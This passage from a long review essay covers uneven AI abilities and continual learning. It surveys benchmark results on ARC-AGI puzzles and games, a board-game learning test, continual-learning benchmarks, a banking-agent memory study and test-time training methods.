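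In the spring of 2026, models did very poorly at these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that carried forward only the notes it selected. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long sessions. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

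The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 99.9% with suspicion. Buyers should know about both numbers, but the headline goes too far. The second harness kept Astra's own thoughts about the game in progress, not a file of solved games. Ruth would also do worse if someone took away her scrap paper after every step, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't read charts. A tester who removes too much can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, this happened to GPT-5.6 Sol because its harness did much the same to it.

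Even the lower score is far above what models achieved in the spring, and Astra had to work out the games as it played. The gap seems to have closed on games of this type. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

On long-term memory, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes from the same games that Astra can teach itself within a session, but that "the learning dies with the run," although saved notes can carry some of it into later sessions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found in September that nobody had tested Astra directly for other proposed signs of general intelligence. Low counting scores in *HumanSightBench* showed in November that models' vision also remains patchy.

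Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would deal with every missing ability except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and has since become more confident. A model with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, so Khoja must expect continual learning to be at least half solved by then.

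### Does it matter if a gap is only hidden?

People often use tools to hide gaps in their abilities. Pharmacists look up doses, pilots use checklists, and a manager who can't do long division uses a spreadsheet. *Continual Learning*, a blog post that agrees with the AGI definition about memory, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. Many people can't remember this either, and a chart on the fridge solves the problem for both them and the robot.

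An employer who buys results has little reason to care how an agent gets them. Colin made 8 mistakes per thousand and Ruth made 50, so if all mistakes are equally serious, the office should prefer him. Stored help also has advantages. Someone can check Colin's file, correct an entry or hand the file to his replacement. It is usually better to look up facts that change every year, such as tax rates, than to remember them.

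However, a mistake on a new chart may cost more than one on an old chart, because new charts tend to arrive when something unusual has happened, such as a merger or a product recall, and are often the ones that matter most. With the numbers above, Colin is the better choice only if a mistake on a new chart costs less than about 6.6 times as much as one on an old chart. If a mistake on an old chart costs $10 and one on a new chart costs $1,000, Colin's mistakes cost the office about $8,000 per thousand charts and Ruth's cost about $1,000.

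The file's coverage can also drop suddenly. If the office switches to new software that redraws 40% of its charts, Colin's score falls from 99.2% to 68%, although his ability to read charts hasn't changed. Ruth's score stays at 95%. A firm that tested both clerks before the switch would have learned almost nothing about how well Colin would work after it.

I think misplaced trust is the more serious danger, because it makes the other problems worse. Once Colin has been at 99.2% for a year, a sensible manager stops checking his work and may send him the charts for the board meeting. People assume that a good record on one set of charts means skill with charts in general. That assumption is reasonable with Ruth, but it misleads people about jagged models. Harness results create a similar risk. A company that picked Astra because of its 99.9%, then ran it in software that discards its reasoning,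 might get something closer to the 62.7%.

This danger is much smaller if the agent can tell when its notes don't apply. If Colin said "I don't have this one", he would send about ten charts in a thousand to a colleague and do no harm. A pharmacist who relies on a table of adult doses will still stop when the patient is a baby. But recognizing a new case often takes some of the ability the agent lacks. Colin may not see that a chart with a familiar line has an unfamiliar axis, so he may be confident when he shouldn't be. Whether a hidden gap is acceptable therefore depends more on whether the agent can recognize such cases than on how good its notes are.

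### If the ability to learn is uneven too

Patel's argument needed an extra premise, that a model which learned on the job would learn about equally well everywhere. If so, time would do most of the work. Take the model that scores 90 at coding and 40 at video editing, and suppose practice removes a fixed share *r* of whatever shortfall is left each month. Starting from a score of *a*, the score after *n* months is

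100 − (100 − *a*)(1 − *r*)^*n*

If *r* is 20% for both skills, the 50-point gap shrinks to about 3 points within a year. If *r* is 20% for coding but only 2% for editing, the gap first grows slightly and is still 46 points after a year and 37 after two. If the job's feedback can't teach editing at all, *r* for editing is zero and the gap widens towards 60. These figures understate the real gap because the scale stops at 100, while coders can go on to harder problems.

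There is good reason to expect *r* to differ, because learning from a mistake requires noticing it, working out the cause and choosing a better approach, all of which draw on the skill in question. A model that can't see where two lines cross will have trouble writing itself a useful note about the crossing it missed. Learning would then reproduce the unevenness it was supposed to remove, because the weakness that caused the mistake also makes the model worse at learning from it.

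There is some evidence for this. Fu and colleagues' fine-tuning helped GPT-4.1 proportionally more with the clocks it already read well than with those it read badly. Liu's model had to diagnose its own failure before it could edit its weights. In one family of models, only the largest managed this, while the smaller ones made no edit or made edits that broke them. This compares different models rather than one model's skills, but it shows that learning of this kind depends on abilities the model must already have.

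People's learning isn't perfectly general either. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik says that abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. An AI that learned faster might likewise get worse at something else.

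A strong skill can sometimes make up for a weak one. When Astra could run its own code, ARC Prize observed it writing programs that read the game board, tracked what was happening and searched for good moves. A model that codes well but reads images poorly might write a program to measure charts, and a good program would work on new charts too. A person can also diagnose a problem that the agent can't, as an experienced editor does for a trainee. Weak skills can therefore improve, but this depends on having a suitable tool or teacher.

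Around the end of 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, drew a related distinction between the general but shallow ability a model gets from pretraining and the deep, creative skill it gets from reinforcement learning. The deep skill is limited to areas that developers pick by hand before release. Nesov argued that the first systems to learn on the job might adapt only at the shallow level. An agent would learn about a firm's customers, software and habits, but it would not become as good at negotiation as it already was at mathematics. Even this shallow learning could be worth a lot of money and put many people out of work.

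If Nesov is right, learning on the job would close many gaps in local knowledge but leave the deepest unevenness in place. One reader replied that continual learning should still let AI handle much longer tasks. Both could be true, since an agent might work reliably for weeks without gaining any new deep skill. Astra's performance in games is harder to classify as local knowledge or deep skill. It mastered unfamiliar rules within a session, without any change to its weights, and in fewer actions than most people. That looks deeper than learning where a firm keeps its invoices, although reinforcement learning before release may have taught Astra how to explore a game.

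Nesov made an exception for a system that could run reinforcement learning on itself. Such a system would identify its own weaknesses, build practice tasks and train on them, without a developer choosing the skill. That could extend deep skill to many more areas. But the system would still need tasks with answers it could check, which again favors coding and mathematics.

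## Whether current agents improve with practice

Learning on the job can even out a model's abilities only if the model does learn. In 2026, several groups tested whether agents improve with practice by repeatedly giving them similar work. They did not change the models' weights, so an agent could keep what it learned only in its context window, notes or saved files.

The better experiments measure gain, which is an agent's score with its accumulated experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. A score that rises over time is weak evidence of learning, because the later tasks may be easier. A high score is even weaker evidence, because a strong model can do well from the start and learn nothing.

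### Ten playthroughs of a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has an agent play the opening part of Earthborne Rangers ten times. In this card-based game, the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI picked it because it needs very little spatial reasoning and is obscure, so models probably haven't memorized how to play it well. Each playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. It knows that only the last two playthroughs count, and its result is the better of those two. It gets the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a folder for notes. The notes matter because the harness compacts the session several times in each playthrough.

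Careless play in this game leaves the player fewer rounds per day. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which launched the test on July 1. Random play takes 3.5 per round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each took 2.1, so they got roughly half as many rounds as the expert.

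Practice didn't improve the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced player had completed. Newer models beat older ones only because they started out better. The agents experimented very little. A player builds a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI counted 32 broad types of deck, but every agent used one type for at least half of its practice games, and some never tried another.

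To check whether the agents were simply bad at taking notes, Epoch gave them a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which is a modest gain for something close to an answer key. The agents' own notes were therefore only part of the problem. A player can know to deal with dangerous animals first and still misjudge which animal is dangerous this turn. Epoch later wrote a more detailed guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, which helped more.

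At the end of July, Epoch added a learning score, its version of gain. Epoch runs the same model again with only two playthroughs, tells the model to score as high as possible right away, and subtracts that result from the ten-playthrough result. If an agent completes 6 objectives in the two-playthrough run and 11 in the ten-playthrough run, its learning score is 5. Both figures are the better of two games, so luck helps both equally.

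The first learning scores, in July, were negative or indistinguishable from zero. Epoch AI reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Five is almost a quarter of the available objectives, though it may slightly overstate the model's improvement because it is the best result from several settings.

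Epoch also recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out, and had them play under nearly the same conditions in July and August. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus for completing ten objectives, a threshold Epoch labelled "better than AI". The best player completed all 21 objectives. The label was soon outdated, because frontier models since the release of GPT-6 Astra have beaten the median player on average and occasionally matched the best one.

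Comparing how much people and models learned is harder. Epoch couldn't reset a player's memory, so it measured people's improvement by subtracting their score in the first two games from their score in the last two. The players knew that the early games didn't count, which could make their improvement look bigger than it was, though Epoch saw no one play those games badly on purpose.

### The card that Epoch banned

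Astra got its best results by exploiting a single card that lets the player avoid most of the fatigue and slow travel that make the game difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the test's designers, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts this way. Earlier models had played the card too, but unlike the best human player, none of them worked out how much it could do.

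Epoch banned the card on September 22 because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Finding the trick was an achievement, and an employer would be delighted with an agent that found one like it. But the card hides a gap, like Colin's file of charts, because a player who relies on it doesn't have to get better at managing fatigue. A perfect score also doesn't show that practice helped, since a clever enough player might spot the card in the first game. Epoch reran several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores.

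### What the auditors objected to

Epoch hired Generality Labs, a firm that audits benchmarks, to review the first version of the test in July. The auditors thought that the test was extremely well built as a game but that its setup held back the learning it was supposed to measure. Agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction.

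Epoch declined both suggestions because it considers keeping notes in order and coping with compaction part of the ability being tested. The auditors also wanted many more playthroughs. Epoch tried 18 but went back to ten because the extra games cost a lot and made little difference. It agreed that the effect of notes should be isolated, and it offers the two-playthrough runs as an approximation. It concedes that agents could probably learn more than the test shows.

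One side wants to know how an agent behaves without special help, which matters to someone deciding whether to use it next month. The other wants to know whether the model can learn at all, so it should be tested with whatever help might let it do so. The answer may depend heavily on the harness. When Epoch varied how full the context window could get before compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with early compaction, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Out of 21 objectives, those differences amount to 2.8 and 2.5, about as much as most frontier models in October gained from eight extra games.

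### Six kinds of work with something to discover

Results from one game are limited evidence of how agents would perform at work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of tasks in six areas: fixing software bugs, mapping radio transmitters, estimating survival from clinical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by doing the tasks. For example, one of the poker opponents never folds.

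In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The columns have cryptic names, and prices for electronics are in cents while other prices are in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after three queries scores 1 − 3/15, or 0.8, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers what it found needs fewer queries on later questions. After question 20, some tables get new names and electronics get a new price column. The outdated column remains, so an agent that relies too heavily on its memory will report old prices.

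For each task *t*, the gain is

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ − *f*ₜ

where *r*ₜ is the system's reward with its experience and *f*ₜ is the reward of the same system starting fresh. To compare areas with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

*G* = (*R* − *F*) / (*M* − *F*)

*R* and *F* are the average rewards with and without experience, and *M* is the highest possible average. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, averaged 0.551 on the database questions with experience and 0.205 without it. It gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, so its normalized gain was 43.6%.

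The headline result was that the simplest method won. Keeping the whole history in the context window gave Sonnet 4.6 the highest normalized gain of any system, 25.4% on average. The paper came out in June 2026, and the live leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, showed somewhat different figures on November 25:

| Method | Model | Gain in June paper | Gain on leaderboard, November 25 |
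| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% |

The notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after each task. ACE was the most expensive, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with its whole history.

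Plain context clearly beat ACE, and in June it beat the notepad by a wide margin with GPT-5.4. But it only tied with Mem0 on the same model, and by November Mem0 was ahead on gain. The paper's margins of error are about 3 to 9 points, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods by. The sequences were also fairly short. In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk about the benchmark, Asawa (2026) cautions that they may have been too short to expose the limits of plain context, and doesn't expect plain context to be the eventual solution.

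### Gains that differed by area

The averages conceal very different results in the six areas. The figures below are for Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. They come from dividing the paper's totals by the highest possible reward in each area:

| Area | Fresh start | With experience | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales forecasting | 43% | 83% | 71% |
| Database questions | 16% | 38% | 25% |
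| Radio transmitters | 22% | 41% | 24% |
| Software bugs | 37% | 51% | 23% |
| Clinical studies | 18% | 24% | 7% |
| Poker | 28% | 30% | 3% |

Of the six areas, the agent was already best at sales forecasting, and it improved most there. The gap between its best and worst areas grew from 27 points to about 60. These results cover only one system on six tasks, and a percentage means something different in poker than in forecasting, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the agent got better with experience and its scores became more uneven, as the argument about uneven learning predicts.

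Experience can also make an agent worse. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the largest gain of all 12 systems in sales forecasting, but the same notepad cut its poker winnings by almost two-thirds. The model and method were the same, so the difference must come from the tasks. In forecasting, an agent can save data and code that stay useful the next year. Poker opponents change without warning, so an agent that relies on a confident note about the last opponent can do worse than it would with no note.

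Asawa and colleagues found that agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They also describe agents ignoring useful evidence. In the clinical sequence, an agent with a notepad had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients when it reached the 15th of 20 studies. That study lacked the data for 28 of the groups. The agent had stored the relevant information from earlier studies but didn't see that it applied. It decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same estimates.

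Other agents changed their minds too easily. In the sales sequence, an agent decided after one score that it had overestimated sales of king-size beds in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it decided it had underestimated them, and forecast growth from 321 to 580. Each score was a single number covering 75 forecasts, so the agent couldn't have learned much from it about beds, and a forecast between the two would have been more sensible.

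### A second try at professional assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses work that looks more like a job. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent must first list which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then add those fixes to the old design, and finally write a notice for customers. It must pass each level to reach the next, by satisfying every item on a checklist of about 27.

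Seventeen combinations of model and harness each took the exam twice. In one run, they had a single attempt per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed and could submit again. Feedback and resubmission raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7%, and it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

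This is weaker evidence of learning than it sounds, because a second attempt raises the pass rate even without feedback. If an agent passes a level 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in two tries is 84% without any learning. Even when an agent uses feedback to fix its work, that doesn't show it will do better on the next task. The exam's designers say that measuring retained knowledge would take a separate run in which the agent forgets everything between tasks. So the 5.3 points mostly reflect how well agents revise their work on a second attempt.

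The exam is more informative about harnesses, the programs that run agents. Six models took it in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With a second attempt allowed, they passed an average of 28.2% of levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. That gap is about twice the median benefit of feedback. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by 5.5 points after feedback in Hermes-Agent and got slightly worse in OpenClaw.

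### A bank agent that learned from corrections

The most encouraging result comes from *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), which tested customer service agents on 97 simulated banking requests. The three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the study, so they have an interest in the outcome. Another model played the customer, and the agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Each request came up four times. One agent kept no memory, one was told after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and one also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The last two wrote short rules for themselves in the form "when this happens, do that".

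Mistral Large, an open-weights model, succeeded 6.4% of the time without memory, 10.3% with the verdicts and 17.0% with the corrections. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 requests that it had never solved without memory. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, improved from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. With corrections, it solved 26 of the 97 requests in the first round and 48 in the fourth.

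The agents may only have been storing answers, since the same requests kept coming back. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent still has to recognize which rule applies. They add that each model also improved when it used the other's notes, but this isn't very convincing, because a file of correct answers in plain English would help another model too.

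Their own data contain a better test. Every request had its first round before any had its second, so by the time an agent reached the last few requests, it had notes on nearly all the others. If those lessons had carried over, the agent should have done clearly better than the baseline in the first round, but it did only slightly better. Mistral with corrections solved 9 requests against the baseline's 6, and Sonnet solved 26 against 22. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each request depends on its own rule, which is plausible. Still, the agents were learning roughly as Colin did. They became much better at cases they had seen but showed little sign of becoming better at banking. That could be valuable to a bank whose customers keep bringing the same problems.

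### Researchers that start faster and finish level

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on related but different problems, which makes stored answers less useful. The agents had 30 minutes to build the best prediction model they could for a dataset, then moved on to a similar dataset. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from task to task, and another started fresh every time.

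Qin and colleagues scored the final result out of 100. They also averaged the score of the best solution so far over the whole half hour, which rewards speed. An agent that reaches 80 after 5 minutes and stays there averages about 67, while one that gets there after 15 minutes averages 40. These are the gains from keeping experience:

| Agent | Average over the half hour | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- |
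| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents were faster with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better. A quarter of the way through, experienced agents led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the early lead came from producing a working solution sooner, over 9 minutes sooner in Kimi's case. After that, the experienced agents were no better at improving their solutions.

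The smaller speed gains are uncertain. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated runs, and its speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repeats, which is more than the average gain for two of the five agents.

Another experiment casts doubt on how much the content of the experience mattered. On a series of energy forecasting problems, agents started each task fresh but received summary cards from earlier work, either on the same kind of problem or from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Perhaps the cards mainly reminded the agents of good general habits, such as checking a solution before submitting it. Very specific advice sometimes backfired. In one case, it kept Sonnet working on a weaker type of model than it might otherwise have found.

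### Models, tasks and harnesses

The sharpest disagreement dates from July 2026, when Epoch found almost no learning and Tablan and colleagues found that corrections more than doubled an agent's success rate. A better model can't explain the difference, since Tablan's agent used Mistral Large, which is weaker than the models that failed to improve at Epoch's board game. The tasks explain more of it, because a banking request often depends on one rule that fits in a sentence, whereas playing the game well takes hundreds of small judgments that are hard to write down. Feedback matters too, since the banking agent could see the correct actions after a failure, while the game showed players only the outcome. With only a verdict of success or failure as feedback, Mistral Large's improvement shrank from 10.6 points to 3.9.

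The studies also seem to disagree about notes, but here they made different comparisons. Tablan and colleagues compared notes with having no memory, while Asawa and colleagues compared them with keeping the entire history in context, which is much harder to beat but becomes impossible as the history grows.

Newer models seem to learn faster. The board game stayed mostly the same between July and October, and learning scores rose from around zero to between two and five objectives. Epoch also made its instructions clearer in August, which may explain some of the increase. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* found something similar with a different method. On 18 tasks where models released between September 2025 and May 2026 started with similar scores, the newer ones improved significantly faster over two hours.

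In Qin and colleagues' study, though, the strongest models benefited least from experience. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best final results without experience and slightly worse results with it. Both findings can be right. A strong model can solve a forecasting problem from scratch within the half-hour limit, so experience adds little to its final result. Two playthroughs are not enough to master Earthborne Rangers, so a model that can learn still has plenty of room to improve.

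Harnesses affect all of these numbers. Using GPT-5.4 in every test, Asawa and colleagues measured gains of between 7.8% and 20.2%, depending on how the system stored its experience. A poor result may therefore be due more to the way the system keeps notes than to the model. Results for the newest models on several of these tests would help. In late November the Continual Learning Bench leaderboard still listed only models from April 2026 or earlier, so nobody yet knows whether Opus 5.5's progress at the board game extends to databases or clinical studies.

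## Training on each task at test time: the evidence from ARC-AGI

None of those agents changed its weights, so their results can't show whether training on new work would achieve more than taking notes. The longest record of systems that do train on each new task comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019.

Each puzzle in the original test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets a new input grid and has at most two tries to produce its output with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The rules rely only on ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practising on old puzzles shouldn't reveal the answer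 to a new one.

Chollet built the test to measure how efficiently a system turns its existing knowledge and new experience into skill at something unfamiliar. He argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill by training a system on enough data. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. By Chollet's measure, the first is far more intelligent.

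For years these puzzles were among AI's weakest areas. Two people who tried the 100 hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-3 scored 0% on the public ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the top contest score rose only from 20% in 2020 to 33% in early 2024, a period in which language models improved at many other tasks.

The test now has three editions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing.

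### One puzzle, step by step

People usually give an LLM such a puzzle by putting the example pairs in its context window and asking for the answer. Test-time training also trains the model on those examples, changing its weights before it answers. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using this method on ARC-AGI by 2023. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of it in detail.

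Take this made-up puzzle, in which B, R and G are blue, red and green cells and the dots are black:

```
         Example 1   Example 2   Example 3   Test

Input    . R .       G . .       . B .       R . G
         . . .       . . B       . G .       B . .
         B . .       . . .       . . R       . . .

Output   . . .       . . .       . . .       ?
         . . .       . . .       . B .
         B R .       G . B       . G R
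```

The coloured cells fall to the bottom of their columns and stack up. The right answer therefore has red on top of blue at the left, and green in the bottom right corner. Akyürek and colleagues' method would handle the puzzle roughly like this:

1. Make practice problems by hiding one known output at a time. With the output of Example 3 hidden, the model has to work it out from Examples 1 and 2. Three examples give three such problems, and swapping the order of the two visible examples makes six.
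2. Transform each problem by rotating it, mirroring it or changing its colours. After a quarter turn clockwise, for instance, the cells slide left instead of falling. Twenty versions of each problem would make 120, and the method allows up to 250.
3. Train a small adapter on these problems.
4. Ask the trained model for the real answer several times, with the whole puzzle rotated or flipped in different ways, and turn each answer back.
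5. Hold a vote. The program shortlists the most common answers within each kind of rotation or flip, then submits the two most common overall.
6. Throw the adapter away and start the next puzzle from the original model.

In symbols, if the examples are (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₖ, *y*ₖ), practice problem *d*ⱼ shows all of them except number *j* and asks for *y*ⱼ given *x*ⱼ. Training starts from the original weights and looks for

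θ* = argmin Σⱼ Σₜ *L*(*t*(*d*ⱼ); θ)

Here *t* runs over the transformations, and the loss *L* is high when the model gives the correct output a low probability. Only Example 3 has two coloured cells in one column. A model that had seen only the other two examples might assume that the upper cell disappears, and training on the practice problem that hides Example 3 would correct that assumption.

Because of the last step, this is not continual learning, and the model has to train again for every puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one powerful graphics processor, or about seven minutes each.

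### How much the training helped

Akyürek and colleagues began with an 8-billion-weight model they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles of the same kind. It solved 18.3% of the 400 public puzzles, and 47.1% with test-time training and voting. Using another team's fine-tuned model instead raised this to 53.0%, and adding that team's program-writing system raised it to 61.9%. The average person scored 60.2% on the same puzzles, so they are harder for people than the first two testers' results suggested.

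The combined system scored only 47.5% on a less exposed set of puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that those puzzles differed more from the training data. They also acknowledge that the model may have seen public puzzles during pretraining, and that they used 80 of the 400 public puzzles to choose some settings. The improvement from 18.3% to 47.1% is more trustworthy than either score alone, since any leaked puzzles would also have helped the model without test-time training.

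They used those 80 puzzles and a smaller model to find out which parts of the method mattered:

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 29 |
| One adapter shared by all the puzzles | 22 |
| Each example as a separate question, with no others shown | 18 |
| No transformations | 13 |

Removing the transformations hurt performance the most. People had supplied the knowledge that a puzzle's rule still holds when the puzzle is rotated, which turned three examples into a hundred or more. The method will probably be hard to use at work, because nobody knows of an equivalent transformation for something like a refund policy.

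A second experiment gives some idea of how much training helps without that trick. Akyürek and colleagues gave a model ten solved examples of each of the 27 varied text tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Average accuracy was 50.5% with the examples in context and 57.8% with training on them. Accuracy rose by at least 5 percentage points on nine tasks, including one about matching brackets. It fell by at least 2 points on two others, including evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it dropped from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps most when a task follows a clear pattern and least when it needs step-by-step calculation, though they leave the question open.

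Sharing one adapter across tasks helped on the text tasks, although it had hurt on the ARC puzzles. The text tasks have different instructions, so the model can tell them apart, and some train related skills. The ARC puzzles all look alike, and training on one can easily interfere with solving another.

### The contests of 2024 and 2025

ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, offered $600,000 in 2024 to the first team to solve 85% of the hidden puzzles. Nobody did, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI reached that score using test-time training, but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code private. The winning team, the ARChitects, also used test-time training and scored 53.5%.

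According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted the output grid directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%. But other systems did well without changing their weights. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, scoring about 42%. The best single entries, with or without weight changes, scored around 40%. The two kinds tended to solve different puzzles, so all the top scores came from combining them.

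The first edition was also easier to game than Chollet had intended. In 2020, crude programs that searched through combinations of simple operations together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, although no single entry solved more than 20%. Some of the later progress may therefore have been on puzzles that didn't need much intelligence in Chollet's sense.

ARC-AGI-2 was meant to fix this, and each of its puzzles was solved by at least two ordinary people. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) set out the rules for that year's contest, in which entries ran offline on four graphics processors and a score of 85% would win $700,000. The winner, NVARC, combined test-time training with a great many artificial puzzles and scored 24%, at a cost of only 20 cents a puzzle. Test-time training had brought an 8-billion-weight model close to the average person's score on the first edition, but on the second it was again far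 below people.

### Networks that know only puzzles

Akyürek and colleagues' model was trained on a large amount of text before it was given any grids, but some of the most surprising entries in 2025 were not trained on text at all. One of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, won that year's prize for the best paper. It has 7 million weights, about a thousandth as many as Akyürek and colleagues' model, and builds on an earlier small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then revises the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

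CompressARC goes further by starting with 76,000 random weights for each puzzle and training on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. If the rule is "cells fall", stating the inputs and the rule takes less space than writing out every cell of three output grids, so training for a shorter description favors finding the rule. CompressARC solved 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set, taking about 20 minutes a puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

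*ARC Prize 2025* points out that these networks do all their important task-specific training at test time. Broad knowledge can't explain their scores, so a few examples evidently contain enough information for a network to learn some rules almost from scratch. But the networks' abilities are also extremely uneven. A CompressARC network that has just solved the falling-cells puzzle can solve only that puzzle.

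### Reasoning models caught up without changing their weights

While contestants refined test-time training, the large labs trained models to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on ARC-AGI-1, well above the 61.9% scored by the best system from Akyürek and colleagues. A model like this proposes a rule in words, checks it against the examples and tries again if it doesn't fit, all without changing its weights.

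*ARC Prize 2025* treats this as the same basic process as test-time training. In both, the system starts with a rough solution and uses feedback to improve it. The solution is a line of reasoning here and a set of weights in test-time training. A program around the model can also run this process. One such program, built by the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

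More recent scores show how much the amount of reasoning matters. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, cite results from ARC Prize for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 100 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It solved 16 at its lowest reasoning setting and 55 at its highest, with the same weights. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on samples from the first two editions, allowing three examples and a single answer. Its scores below are therefore not official ones:

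| Edition | Model | Score | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | Lenton and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Luna | 70.3% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | Lenton and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Kimi K3 | 55% | ARC Prize |
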